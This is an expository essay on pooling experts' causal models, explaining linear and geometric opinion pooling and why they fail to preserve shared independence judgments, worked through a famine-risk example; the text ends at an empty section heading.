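# Aggregating experts' causal models and the failure to preserve independence

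## Expert causal models and the rules for pooling them

A causal model describes which factors in a system influence which others, usually with probabilities attached. Economists and epidemiologists use such models routinely. Where data are scarce, a modeller may have to take both the structure and the probabilities from experts, and experts disagree. Anyone acting on their advice must then combine the models into one or work with several. Statisticians have written extensively about one part of this problem, opinion pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into a single set. They have written much less about how pooling affects the causal beliefs behind those probabilities.

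### Three experts on famine

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, describe an aid agency that consults three experts about the risk of famine in a region so that it can plan relief. The experts agree that the relevant variables are rainfall, crop yield, political conflict and famine, and that rainfall is the main determinant of crop yield, but they disagree about the role of conflict.

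Expert 1 thinks that poor harvests and conflict each cause famine, by separate routes. Expert 2 thinks that conflict leads to famine only by way of the harvest, because fighting disrupts farming. Expert 3 accepts that fighting disrupts farming and adds that it also stops food from reaching people, so that conflict can cause famine even after a decent harvest. With an arrow for each direct influence, the three opinions look like this:

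- Expert 1: rainfall → yield, yield → famine, conflict → famine.
- Expert 2: rainfall → yield, conflict → yield, yield → famine.
- Expert 3: rainfall → yield, conflict → yield, yield → famine, conflict → famine.

Expert 3's graph contains every arrow that either of the others draws. The missing arrows matter just as much. No expert connects rainfall with conflict, and none thinks rainfall affects famine except through the harvest. The experts may also assign different probabilities to drought, to conflict, and to famine after a failed harvest.

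### What a graph saves

Suppose each variable has two values, high and low. There are then 16 combinations, and a joint distribution assigns a probability to each. Since the probabilities must sum to one, an expert needs to supply only 15. Even that is a lot to ask, because, as Bradley and colleagues point out, it is hard to say how probable high rainfall together with low yield, low conflict and high famine might be. The number of combinations also doubles with each added variable, so a model with 20 two-valued variables has over a million.

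Independence makes the task manageable. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. In Expert 2's model, rainfall and famine are related, but they are conditionally independent given the harvest, because someone who already knows the harvest learns nothing more about famine from the rainfall.

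A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, records such judgments in a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows running directly into it, and its descendants are those that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The Markov condition ties the graph to probabilities by requiring that each variable, given its parents, be independent of all other variables except its descendants. A Bayesian network is a DAG with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

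The saving comes from a way of splitting up the joint distribution. Write R for rainfall, C for conflict, Y for yield and F for famine. The laws of probability always allow

Pr(R, C, Y, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(C | R) × Pr(Y | R, C) × Pr(F | R, C, Y),

where the bar means "given". By itself this saves nothing, since the four factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers. But the Markov condition lets each expert strike out everything behind the bar that is not a parent. For Expert 1 the product shrinks to

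Pr(R, C, Y, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(C) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(F | Y, C),

which needs 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 numbers. By the same count Expert 2 also needs 8 and Expert 3 needs 10.

Bradley and colleagues do their own count on a fourth graph, an illustration of what a group might settle on. Rainfall affects yield, yield affects conflict, and yield and conflict both affect famine. None of the three experts drew the arrow from yield to conflict, so this graph is not a summary of their views. It needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, against 15 without a graph. The gap widens quickly in bigger models. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) estimate that a graph of m two-valued variables with at most q parents each needs roughly 2^q × m numbers, where the full table needs about 2^m. With 20 variables and at most three parents each, 160 numbers are enough.

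The questions also get easier. An expert has to say, for example, how likely a good harvest is after poor rain, which most agronomists could try to estimate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009) that people's judgments of conditional independence are reliable only when they rest on causal knowledge, so asking about causes directly is the better way to find out what an expert believes.

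### Chain, fork and collider

Every path through a DAG consists of three basic patterns.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, as rainfall affects famine through yield in Expert 2's graph. The two end variables are normally related but become independent once the middle variable is known.

In a fork, a single cause has two effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat bananas and likely to get a migraine, but the bananas don't affect her migraines. Eating bananas and having migraines are therefore correlated overall, but they are independent among days with the deficiency and among days without it. A fork and a chain thus show the same pattern, in which the two end variables are correlated but independent given the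 middle one.

A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, such as yield in Expert 2's graph, which rainfall and conflict both affect. Rainfall and conflict are independent at first, but learning about the harvest makes them dependent. If the crops failed despite good rains, conflict is a more likely explanation than if they failed during a drought, which would explain the failure by itself. News of a famine would have a similar effect, because famine depends on the harvest and so is evidence about it.

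These patterns give a mechanical test for independence, which Pearl calls d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked if it runs through the middle of a chain or fork whose value is known, or through a collider when neither the collider nor any of its descendants is known. If every path is blocked, the graph implies that the two variables are independent. In the famine example, the only path from rainfall to conflict in Expert 1's graph runs into a collider at famine. In the graphs of Experts 2 and 3, every such path runs into a collider at yield or at famine. All three graphs therefore imply that rainfall and conflict are independent, even though the experts' arrows differ.

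The test also shows where the experts differ. Only Expert 1 is committed to yield and conflict being independent, and only Expert 2 holds that conflict gives no further information about famine once the harvest is known. For Expert 3, rainfall is irrelevant to famine only when both the harvest and the conflict are known. Knowing the harvest alone is not enough, because a poor harvest after good rain is evidence of fighting, which also keeps food from getting through.

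A missing arrow imposes some independence, but an arrow permits dependence without guaranteeing it. Two routes of influence could cancel exactly and leave cause and effect statistically independent, though Pearl notes that this requires precisely tuned numbers and is unlikely in practice.

### What probabilities leave open

A chain and a fork imply the same independencies, so no set of probabilities can distinguish them. For example, Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days, each chance is 10%. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she does not.

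In a different story, bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines. Suppose the chance of a banana is 26%, the chance of the deficiency is about 69% after a banana and 3% otherwise, and the migraine figures are unchanged. Every combination of the three variables then has the same probability as before, up to rounding. Someone who only recorded what happened, even over Cheryl's whole lifetime, could not tell which story was true. Knowing the order of events or running an experiment would help.

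*On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two DAGs fit exactly the same probability distributions, and so are equivalent, if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. The chain in either direction and the fork are therefore equivalent to one another, but the collider is not equivalent to any of them. The three famine experts join different pairs of variables, so enough data could in principle distinguish their models. Two experts who disagreed only about whether Cheryl's case was a chain or a fork could give identical probabilities for everything and still disagree.

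Their disagreement would still matter to Cheryl. A causal arrow represents a claim about interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. To calculate the effect, one deletes the arrows leading into that variable, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Suppose Cheryl decides to eat a banana regardless of how she feels. In the fork, her decision breaks the link between eating the banana and her potassium level, so her chance of a migraine is 26%, the same as on any day. In the chain, it is 65%. Both networks have the same joint distribution, so it cannot be used to determine which figure is right.

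The aid agency is in the same position when it considers intervening. If it could guarantee a normal harvest by outside means, regardless of rain or conflict, Expert 2 would expect conflict to have no further effect on famine, while Experts 1 and 3 would expect conflict to continue causing it.

Not everyone thinks causal claims go beyond probabilities in this way, and Bradley and colleagues leave the question open. A reader who thinks causal judgments are only features of probability judgments can treat the graphs as convenient notation. A more practical complication is that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Expert 3's arrow from conflict to famine would become a chain if someone added food distribution as a variable.

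### Two pooling rules

A pooling rule is a function that turns several experts' probability distributions into one. The simplest is linear pooling, a weighted arithmetic average. For n experts and any event A,

Pr(A) = w₁Pr₁(A) + w₂Pr₂(A) + … + wₙPrₙ(A),

where the weights are zero or more and add up to one.

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies instead of adding. It starts from complete states, meaning full combinations of values such as "high rainfall, low yield, low conflict, high famine". For each complete state s,

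Pr(s) = [Pr₁(s)^w₁ × Pr₂(s)^w₂ × … × Prₙ(s)^wₙ] ÷ T,

where T is the total of the bracketed product over all the states, so that the results sum to one. The probability of a wider event, such as famine, is then the sum over the states in which it happens.

Linear and geometric pooling give similar results when the experts' probabilities are moderate. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 50% and geometric pooling about 49%. The results differ more when one expert's probability is near zero. If one expert says 1% and another 50%, linear pooling gives 25.5% and geometric pooling about 9%. Under geometric pooling, if an expert with any weight gives a state zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero. If this happens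 to every state, the results can't be rescaled to sum to one. For this reason Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the rule only for experts who give every state some positive probability.

People usually read the weights as measures of competence. Both formulas give each expert a single weight for everything, so an agency can't give its climatologist more weight on rainfall and its political scientist more weight on conflict. If one expert has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the group's view always equals that expert's, and the rule is called a dictatorship.

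Neither formula mentions arrows. If causal knowledge is to survive pooling, it has to do so through the independencies it leaves in each expert's probabilities. Bradley and colleagues turn this into a condition called independence preservation. For any events X, Y and Z, if every expert i holds that

Prᵢ(X and Y | Z) = Prᵢ(X | Z) × Prᵢ(Y | Z),

then the same equation must hold for the pooled distribution. Taken literally the condition is very demanding, because the events can be any compounds at all, including some that nobody would think to ask about. Pennock and Wellman therefore also consider a weaker version that covers only independence between the model's own basic events, such as drought and conflict.

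Even the weaker version has practical consequences for the agency. Its experts agree that rainfall and conflict are unrelated. If the pooled distribution connects them, a forecast of drought will change the agency's estimate of conflict, and its estimate of the chance that both occur in the same year will depend on a link that none of the experts believes exists. Linear pooling generally creates such a link when the experts disagree about both the probability of drought and the probability of conflict. One response is to choose a graph first and then pool the probabilities, but if the experts draw different arrows or use different variables, the group still needs a way to choose the graph. This leaves open which points of agreement a group can preserve when it combines its experts' models, and which it should.

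## Why averaging probabilities destroys shared independence

The false link that linear pooling creates between drought and political instability can be calculated exactly, and its size depends only on the experts' weights and how far they disagree. Two experts are enough to show this. In an example from Bradley and colleagues, both experts agree that famine comes from drought, D, combined with political instability, I. They also agree that D and I are independent, at least in the short term, but disagree about how probable each is.

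### The size of the false link

Let d₁ and i₁ be the probabilities that Expert 1 gives to drought and to instability, and d₂ and i₂ those of Expert 2. Since both experts treat the events as independent, Expert 1 gives their joint occurrence a probability of d₁i₁, and Expert 2 gives it d₂i₂. Linear pooling with weights w₁ and w₂ yields

Pr(D and I) = w₁d₁i₁ + w₂d₂i₂.

For the group to regard D and I as independent, this would have to equal the product of the two pooled probabilities,

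Pr(D) × Pr(I) = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) × (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂).

Multiplying out the brackets, subtracting, and using the fact that the weights add up to one leaves

Pr(D and I) − Pr(D) × Pr(I) = w₁w₂(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂).

The gap is zero only if one expert has no weight, the two agree about drought, or they agree about instability. Otherwise, drought and instability are dependent in the pooled distribution.

Averaging sometimes causes only a tiny departure from independence. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one expert gives each event a probability of 0.5, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55, and their product is 0.3575. The pooled probability that both events occur is 0.365, a difference of 0.0075, which most planners could ignore.

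The dependence introduced by averaging grows quickly as the experts' disagreement widens. Suppose a pessimist gives drought and instability a probability of 0.9 each, an optimist gives them 0.1 each, and both consider the two events independent. Each event then has an average probability of 0.5, so the chance of both would be 0.25 if independence were preserved. But the pessimist puts the chance of both at 0.81 and the optimist at 0.01, which average to 0.41, so an agency using the averaged forecast would budget for a 41% risk of both disasters instead of 25%.

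The gap can also be negative. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Bill and Sue, who pool their opinions about a biased coin and the weather. Bill gives heads 25% and rain 70%, and Sue gives heads 60% and rain 40%. Both know that rain has no effect on the coin, yet their pooled probability of heads falls from 42.5% to about 38% given rain.

### Where the link comes from

A linear pool is the distribution the agency would get by picking one expert at random, with the weights as the chances, and adopting that expert's opinion. News of a drought is therefore evidence about which expert to trust. After an event, each expert's weight becomes proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert had given to the event, a formula Elkin and Pettigrew take from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In the case above, a drought raises the pessimist's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so the pooled probability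 of instability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

In the terms of the previous section, this is a fork. Which expert is right acts like a common cause of drought and instability, although it causes neither.

Merging records from different populations has the same effect. If one region is dry and violent and another is wet and peaceful, droughts and violence will be correlated in the combined records, even if they are unrelated within each region. Pennock and Wellman credit the British statistician Udny Yule with recognising as early as 1903 that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share.

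With more than two experts, the gap becomes

Pr(D and I) − Pr(D) × Pr(I) = Σ wₖdₖiₖ − (Σ wₖdₖ) × (Σ wₖiₖ),

where each sum runs over all the experts. This is the weighted covariance of the experts' two probabilities, which measures whether those who give drought a higher probability also tend to give instability a higher one. A panel that ranges from general optimists to general pessimists will have a positive covariance. Its pooled distribution will then show drought and instability going together because of the experts' temperaments, whatever the climate is like. Consulting more experts doesn't help unless it changes that pattern.

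With three or more experts, the covariance can happen to be zero even though they disagree about both events. Suppose three equally weighted experts give drought probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and instability probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The first and third experts agree about instability, so their terms in the covariance cancel and averaging preserves independence. Independence would be lost if the agency doubled either of those experts' weights, so nobody could rely on averaging to preserve it.

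### Why linear pooling is hard to avoid

An obvious response is to use another formula. But linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies two conditions which many people would accept at first sight:

- **Event-wise pooling:** the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that same event.
- **Zero preservation:** if every expert gives an event zero probability, so does the group.

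Bradley and colleagues call the former "event-wise independence", but it is unrelated to whether events are independent of each other. János Aczél and Carl Wagner published the basic theorem in 1980, and Kevin McConway published a version for events in general in 1981. The theorem holds whenever there are at least three possible states.

Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof that needs the conditions only for complete states. In a simplified famine example, the three states could be drought with instability, drought without instability, and no drought. For each state, some function turns the experts' probabilities into the group's. Call the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃. Let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for drought with instability, and y their list for drought without it. The group's probabilities must add up to one, so

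f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now suppose all the experts decide that instability can't accompany a drought, and each moves the whole of x over to drought without instability. Everyone now gives the first state zero, so by zero preservation the group does too, and

f₂(x + y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Nobody's opinion about the third state has changed, so its term is the same in both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives f₂(x + y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y). Setting y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, and the same argument works for any pair of states. The group therefore uses a single function f with the property

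f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

This is known as Cauchy's equation. It implies that if the experts all double their probabilities, the group's probability doubles, and the same holds for any other rational multiple. Since probabilities are never negative, f also can't fall as its inputs rise, so the rule extends to irrational multiples. Therefore f must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities. The weights add up to one because the group's probabilities do.

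With only two states there is no third one to hold fixed, and many nonlinear rules satisfy both conditions.

### Only a dictatorship keeps every independence

The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed in the 1970s that groups reach a consensus by weighted averaging. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that averaging could make events dependent even when everyone agreed they were independent. He considered this a serious defect because "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent".

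Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* by proving that, when there are at least three states, the only rules that satisfy event-wise pooling, zero preservation and independence preservation are dictatorships. Laddaga accepted a condition equivalent to zero preservation, so the choice was between event-wise pooling and independence preservation.

The formula for the gap gives a short proof for the case of drought and instability. The two conditions already force linear pooling. Suppose one expert, with weight w, disagrees with all the others about both events, while the others agree with one another. The others then act as a single expert with weight 1 − w, and the gap is w(1 − w) times the product of the two differences of opinion. This is zero only if w is zero or one. The rule must preserve independence whatever the experts think, and any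 expert could be the one who disagrees, so every weight must be zero or one. Because the weights sum to one, a single expert has all the weight.

Lehrer and Wagner's proof has the same structure but uses three states. With three states, two events can be independent only if one of them is certain or impossible. Lehrer and Wagner acknowledge that some readers might find such cases unusual, so they add an example with at least four states and no extreme probabilities. One expert gives the first three states probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9, and everyone else gives them 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9. All the experts regard "the first or second state" as independent of "the second or third", but averaging again preserves this independence only if the first expert's weight is zero or one. Wagner published further theorems on the limits of pooling in 1984.

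### Rules that rescale

These results do not apply to geometric pooling because it is not event-wise. It divides by a total that depends on the probabilities the experts assign to every state. But Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that abandoning event-wise pooling is not enough to preserve shared independence.

Genest and Wagner's theorem, as Pennock and Wellman present it, covers any rule that scores each state using only the experts' probabilities for that state, applies the same scoring function g to every state, and then divides each score by the total. Linear and geometric pooling both work this way, as do most other rules that statisticians have proposed. Genest and Wagner proved that when there are at least five states, the only rules of this kind that preserve every shared independence are dictatorships.

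The idea of the proof is easiest to see with three events: drought, instability and famine. All the experts hold that drought and instability are independent. Let x be their probabilities for the state "no drought, no instability, famine", and y their probabilities for the state in which none of the three happens. Suppose the experts become more worried about famines with other causes, so they move some probability from y to x without changing x + y.

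This change does not affect the experts' opinions about drought and instability. The other six states also keep their scores. For drought and instability to be independent in the pooled distribution, the ratio of "both" to "drought only" must equal the ratio of "instability only" to "neither". Three of those four totals have not changed, so the fourth can't change either. The combined score g(x) + g(y) must therefore depend only on the sum x + y. Genest and Wagner show that a function with this property is a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, plus perhaps a constant. Even with rescaling allowed, a rule that preserves independence must therefore be very close to averaging, which does not preserve independence.

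Pennock and Wellman's weaker requirement, which covers only basic events, helps little. The argument above still works, because it uses only the independence of drought and instability, which are both basic events. But Genest and Wagner's final step, from averaging to dictatorship, no longer works, because a rule that ignores the experts and gives every state the same probability also meets the weaker requirement. Under that rule all basic events are independent, so it preserves any independence between them on which the experts agree.

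To exclude it, Pennock and Wellman add a unanimity condition, under which the group adopts any distribution that all the experts share. This removes the constant and leaves ordinary linear pooling, which their example with the gap of 0.0075 has already ruled out. So with three or more basic events, no rule that works state by state with rescaling can meet this condition, avoid dictatorship and also preserve shared independence between basic events.

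They also show that the impossibility remains even if the group has to preserve only those independences that at least one expert expects to fail once some other event is known. Colliders produce this pattern, as with rainfall and conflict in all three famine experts' graphs. Independences that hold whatever else is known are easier to preserve, and geometric pooling preserves some of them.

### Which premise to give up

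Dropping zero preservation helps very little. Wagner describes a theorem, published with Aczél and C. T. Ng in 1984, showing that when the number of states is finite, every additional rule this allows combines a weighted sum of the experts' distributions with a fixed distribution chosen in advance. If the weights are positive, the fixed distribution acts like an extra expert who never changes their mind, and disagreement with that expert creates false links as before. Some weights can also be negative, in which case the group's probability for a state falls when an expert's rises. Giving the experts no weight can solve the problem, but the result then ignores their opinions.

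A dictatorship is sometimes reasonable. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence agency whose head sees every report, while each officer sees only some of them. If they all started with the same opinions, the group loses nothing by adopting the head's view. An aid agency that consults a climatologist and a political scientist would lose information by adopting either expert's view, since each knows things that the other doesn't.

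All of these theorems also assume that a pooling rule must give an answer for every possible combination of opinions, and their proofs depend on this because they compare what the group would believe under different sets of opinions. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2009) drops the assumption, considers only the opinions that the experts actually hold, and describes several ways to preserve common and significant kinds of independence in this setting. The drawback is that the agency has no settled policy for what to do if an expert changes their mind. An official who chooses the method after seeing the opinions can also partly choose the result.

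Event-wise pooling is the easiest premise to give up, though it has advantages. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) sets them out. A group can handle one question at a time, which takes less information and computation. Nobody can change the group's probability for famine by adding or removing other questions. McConway showed that the condition amounts to requiring that pooling the experts' full distributions and then reading off the probability of famine gives the same answer as pooling their probabilities for famine directly.

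But independence depends on how the probabilities of D, I and "D and I" are related, and event-wise pooling combines the experts' values for each one separately. The pessimist's 0.81 for both disasters could also have come from someone who thinks drought and instability always occur together and gives the pair 81%, and the rule has to treat the two opinions alike when it pools "D and I". Dietrich and List themselves find the condition implausible for artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", where people's views on blizzards and on interest rates are clearly relevant.

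Wagner and Shattuck (2012), in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, go further and call such conditions "radically anti-holistic". One of their reasons is that in practice people choose from a limited set of values, such as whole percentages. *Realistic opinion aggregation* similarly shows that when the set of values is finite, only dictatorships satisfy both event-wise treatment and a minimal respect for unanimity. The basic difficulty is that the average of 20% and 25% is not a whole percentage. This seems less serious than the conflict with independence, because a group can use finer values than its members do.

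### What the group loses

Suppose the agency keeps event-wise pooling for drought and for instability but drops it for their combinations. When the experts agree that the two are independent, it averages their probabilities for each and multiplies the results. With the pessimist and the optimist, this gives the following distribution:

| State | Pessimist | Optimist | Linear pooling | Averaging, then multiplying |
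|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and instability | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Drought only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Instability only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The last column preserves independence but not something else the experts agree on. Both experts think there is an 18% chance of exactly one disaster, but the group puts it at 50%.

The group can keep both of the experts' agreements here only by adopting one expert's whole opinion. If it accepts their shared figure of 0.09 for "drought only" and for "instability only", and also treats the events as independent, then drought and instability must have the same probability p, with p(1 − p) = 0.09. The only solutions are 0.1, which is the optimist's probability for each event, and 0.9, which is the pessimist's.

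This can affect decisions. Suppose a relief plan costs 30 and brings benefits worth 100 if exactly one disaster happens, and nothing otherwise. Both experts expect benefits of 18 and would reject it, but the group expects 50 and would approve it. Elkin and Pettigrew use a theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin to show that, when everyone values outcomes in the same way, linear pooling is the only rule that yields a single distribution and never reverses a unanimous preference of this sort. It never does so because it makes the group's expected benefit a weighted average of the experts' expected benefits. An agency that abandons linear pooling must be prepared to overrule all its experts on some choices.

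Averaging and then multiplying also abandons state-by-state scoring, as any successful rule must when there are enough states, by Genest and Wagner's theorem. The main attraction of such scoring is that the group's relative odds for two states don't depend on the experts' opinions about other states. Under the new rule, however, the odds of instability in a drought year depend partly on what the experts think about years without drought. That is hard to object to here, because if drought has no bearing on instability, opinions about instability in years without drought are just as relevant as opinions about instability in drought years.

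A more awkward problem is that the rule needs a test for when to apply. Always multiplying the averages would impose independence on experts who think drought leads to conflict. But if the rule multiplies only when the experts agree on exact independence, and uses linear pooling otherwise, small changes of opinion can have large effects. Suppose the optimist raises the probability of both disasters from 0.01 to 0.011 and leaves the separate probabilities of drought and instability at 0.1. The optimist no longer regards them as exactly independent, so the group's estimate for both disasters jumps from 25% to about 41%. To avoid this, the agency would have to ask the experts directly whether they think drought and instability are connected, since a slight numerical departure from independence might be only a rounding error.

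## What geometric pooling keeps and what it loses

Geometric pooling avoids this jump because it applies the same formula whether or not the experts think drought and instability are connected. With equal weights, pooling the pessimist's and optimist's forecasts gives a 25% probability that both disasters occur. When the optimist's opinion changes slightly, the pooled probability rises only to about 26%.

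### Two events and four states

An expert who thinks drought and instability are independent gets the probability of both by multiplying, and geometric pooling multiplies too. In the notation of the previous section, the score for both disasters before rescaling is

(d₁i₁)^w₁ × (d₂i₂)^w₂ = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂) × (i₁^w₁ × i₂^w₂).

The first bracket on the right depends only on opinions about drought, and the second only on opinions about instability. The scores for the other three states factor in the same way, with 1 − d or 1 − i in place of d or i when an event does not happen. Rescaling divides all four scores by the same total, so they still factor and the two events stay independent. In the example from Pennock and Wellman where averaging left a gap of 0.0075, geometric pooling gives 0.667 for one event, 0.550 for the other, and their product, 0.367, for both.

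For the pessimist and the optimist, the method gives each of the four states a probability of 0.25, just as averaging and then multiplying does. It therefore has the same drawback of producing a probability of exactly one disaster that differs from both experts' estimates.

Bradley and colleagues nevertheless count geometric averaging among the rules that violate independence preservation, as do Dietrich and List. They are right, because the condition must hold for any number of states. With four states that nobody rules out, two independent events (leaving aside certain and impossible ones) must divide the states into four cells of one state each, so the argument above covers every case. With a fifth state, one cell has to contain two states. That cell's pooled probability is a sum of geometric means, which generally differs from the geometric mean of the sums. Genest and Wagner's impossibility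 theorem also requires at least five states.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a small example of the problem. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan swaps the figures for heavy and light rain but agrees about no rain. Because they disagree about how hard it might rain, geometric pooling over the three states gives no rain a probability of just over 51%, though both of them say 50%.

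### How a shared effect links its causes

Disagreement about famine can affect the pooled probabilities of drought and instability in the same way. Suppose two experts with equal weights each give drought a 50% chance and instability a 50% chance, and consider them independent. Expert 1 gives famine a 90% chance if both happen and 10% otherwise. Expert 2 gives famine a 10% chance in every case.

Both experts give each combination of drought and instability a probability of 1/4. For drought with instability, the scores with and without famine add up to

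1/4 × [√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9)] = 1/4 × 0.6.

For each of the other three combinations, the experts agree about famine and the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Rescaling gives the following results:

| Combination | Expert 1's chance of famine | Expert 2's chance of famine | Bracket | Pooled probability of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and instability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| Drought only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.278 |
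| Instability only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.278 |

The pooled probability of both disasters is therefore 1/6, or about 0.167. Each disaster has a pooled probability of 4/9, and 4/9 × 4/9 is about 0.198, so the two disasters are no longer independent. News of a drought would lower the group's estimate of instability from 44% to 37.5%, while both experts' estimates would stay at 50%.

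The bracket causes the trouble. For any combination of drought, d, and instability, i, its general form is

K(d, i) = Σ Pr₁(f | d, i)^w₁ × Pr₂(f | d, i)^w₂,

where the sum runs over famine and no famine. K is one if the experts agree about what would follow from that combination, and it falls as they disagree. *Information from coincidences* makes this more exact with an identity for the total by which geometric pooling rescales. According to *Information from coincidences* (2026), the negative logarithm of that total is the smallest weighted average divergence that any compromise distribution can have from the experts' distributions. (The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) In the famine example the best compromise after a drought with instability is a 50% chance of famine, and its average divergence is −ln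 0.6, or about 0.51.

Geometric pooling thus lowers the probability of a situation, sometimes greatly, when experts disagree about its consequences. Suppose the model had ten separate consequences like famine, each with the same pattern of disagreement and all independent of one another given drought and instability. K would be 0.6 to the tenth power, and the pooled chance of both disasters would be 0.2%, although both experts put it at 25%.

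Drought and instability would stay independent if K split into one factor that depends only on drought and another that depends only on instability. In a chain or a fork, disagreement about the effects of the single middle variable changes only that variable's pooled probability, so the end variables remain independent once the middle one is known. In a collider, K can depend on the combination of the two parents.

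### The independences that survive

Geometric pooling always keeps some independences. By Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 3, if every expert thinks that a variable A is independent of all the remaining variables in the model given a set of variables W, then the same independence holds in the pooled distribution.

The important restriction is that A, W and X together make up the whole model. Each expert's probability for a complete state is then

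Prₖ(A, W, X) = Prₖ(A | W) × Prₖ(W, X).

Raising these products to the experts' weights and multiplying them gives one factor without X and another without A. Once W is known, this is the same as the case with two events and four states, and K does not appear because there is no other variable to sum out.

In the original famine example, all three experts think rainfall is irrelevant to famine once yield and conflict are known. That judgment involves all four variables, so geometric pooling preserves it. They also think rainfall and conflict are unrelated, but that judgment leaves out yield and famine, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that pooling will preserve it.

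This is why the proposition suits a Markov network, an undirected graph in which each variable is independent of all the others given its direct neighbours. If every expert's distribution fits the same Markov network, the pooled distribution fits it too. A Bayesian network can also represent independences that disappear when another variable becomes known, which an undirected graph cannot do.

### Building a graph for the pooled distribution

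Pennock and Wellman turn the proposition into a recipe for combining several Bayesian networks:

1. In each expert's graph, join every pair of parents that share a child.
2. Replace all the arrows with plain links.
3. Take the union of the graphs, keeping a link if it appears in at least one of them.
4. Triangulate the result, which means adding links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
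5. Turn the links back into arrows, following an order of the variables that comes from the triangulation.

The fourth step is necessary because putting arrows on a loop of four variables with no other edges between them always creates either a cycle or a new collider. A new collider would imply an independence that the pooled distribution may not have.

For the three famine experts, the first step links yield and conflict in Expert 1's graph, because both cause famine there. It links rainfall and conflict in the other two graphs, because both affect yield. The union then contains every possible link except the one between rainfall and famine. No further links are needed, because the only loop of four already has a shortcut between yield and conflict. With the variables ordered conflict, rainfall, yield, famine, the final network needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 numbers, more than any expert's own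 network but fewer than the full table. Linear pooling would do worse here, because its network would generally have every possible link, as Pennock and Wellman note.

That order produces an arrow from conflict to rainfall, and reversing the arrow would make rainfall a cause of conflict. None of the experts accepts either causal claim. The network represents the pooled probabilities correctly, but the agency can't use it to predict the effects of interventions.

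Taking the union can also connect variables that have no common effect in anyone's graph. Suppose Expert 1 thinks drought affects food prices and conflict affects nothing, while Expert 2 thinks conflict affects prices and drought affects nothing. Both regard drought and conflict as independent whatever else they learn. Geometric pooling preserves independences this strong if the experts share a Markov network, but it can lose them if the networks differ, contrary to Pennock and Wellman's claim that it preserves them. Suppose drought and conflict each have a 50% chance. Expert 1 thinks the chance of high prices is 90% in a drought and 10% otherwise, and Expert 2 thinks the same about conflict. With equal weights, the pooled probability of drought and conflict together is 31.25%, rather than the 25% that independence would give. The union shows the new connection as a path from drought through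 prices to conflict.

Even if everyone agrees on the graph, the extra links can greatly increase the number of probabilities the network needs. For example, if there are 20 independent two-valued causes and each pair has its own two-valued effect, the experts' shared network needs only 780 probabilities. Joining the parents of each effect links every cause to every other, and the causes alone then need over a million. Pennock and Wellman warn that triangulation can also make a network grow exponentially.

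Once the agency has the network, it can pool the experts' probabilities for the last variable directly, one row of the table at a time. It has to fill in the other tables in reverse order, correcting each for disagreements about later variables. Pennock and Wellman's method for doing this is efficient if no variable in the final network has many parents.

### New evidence and missing variables

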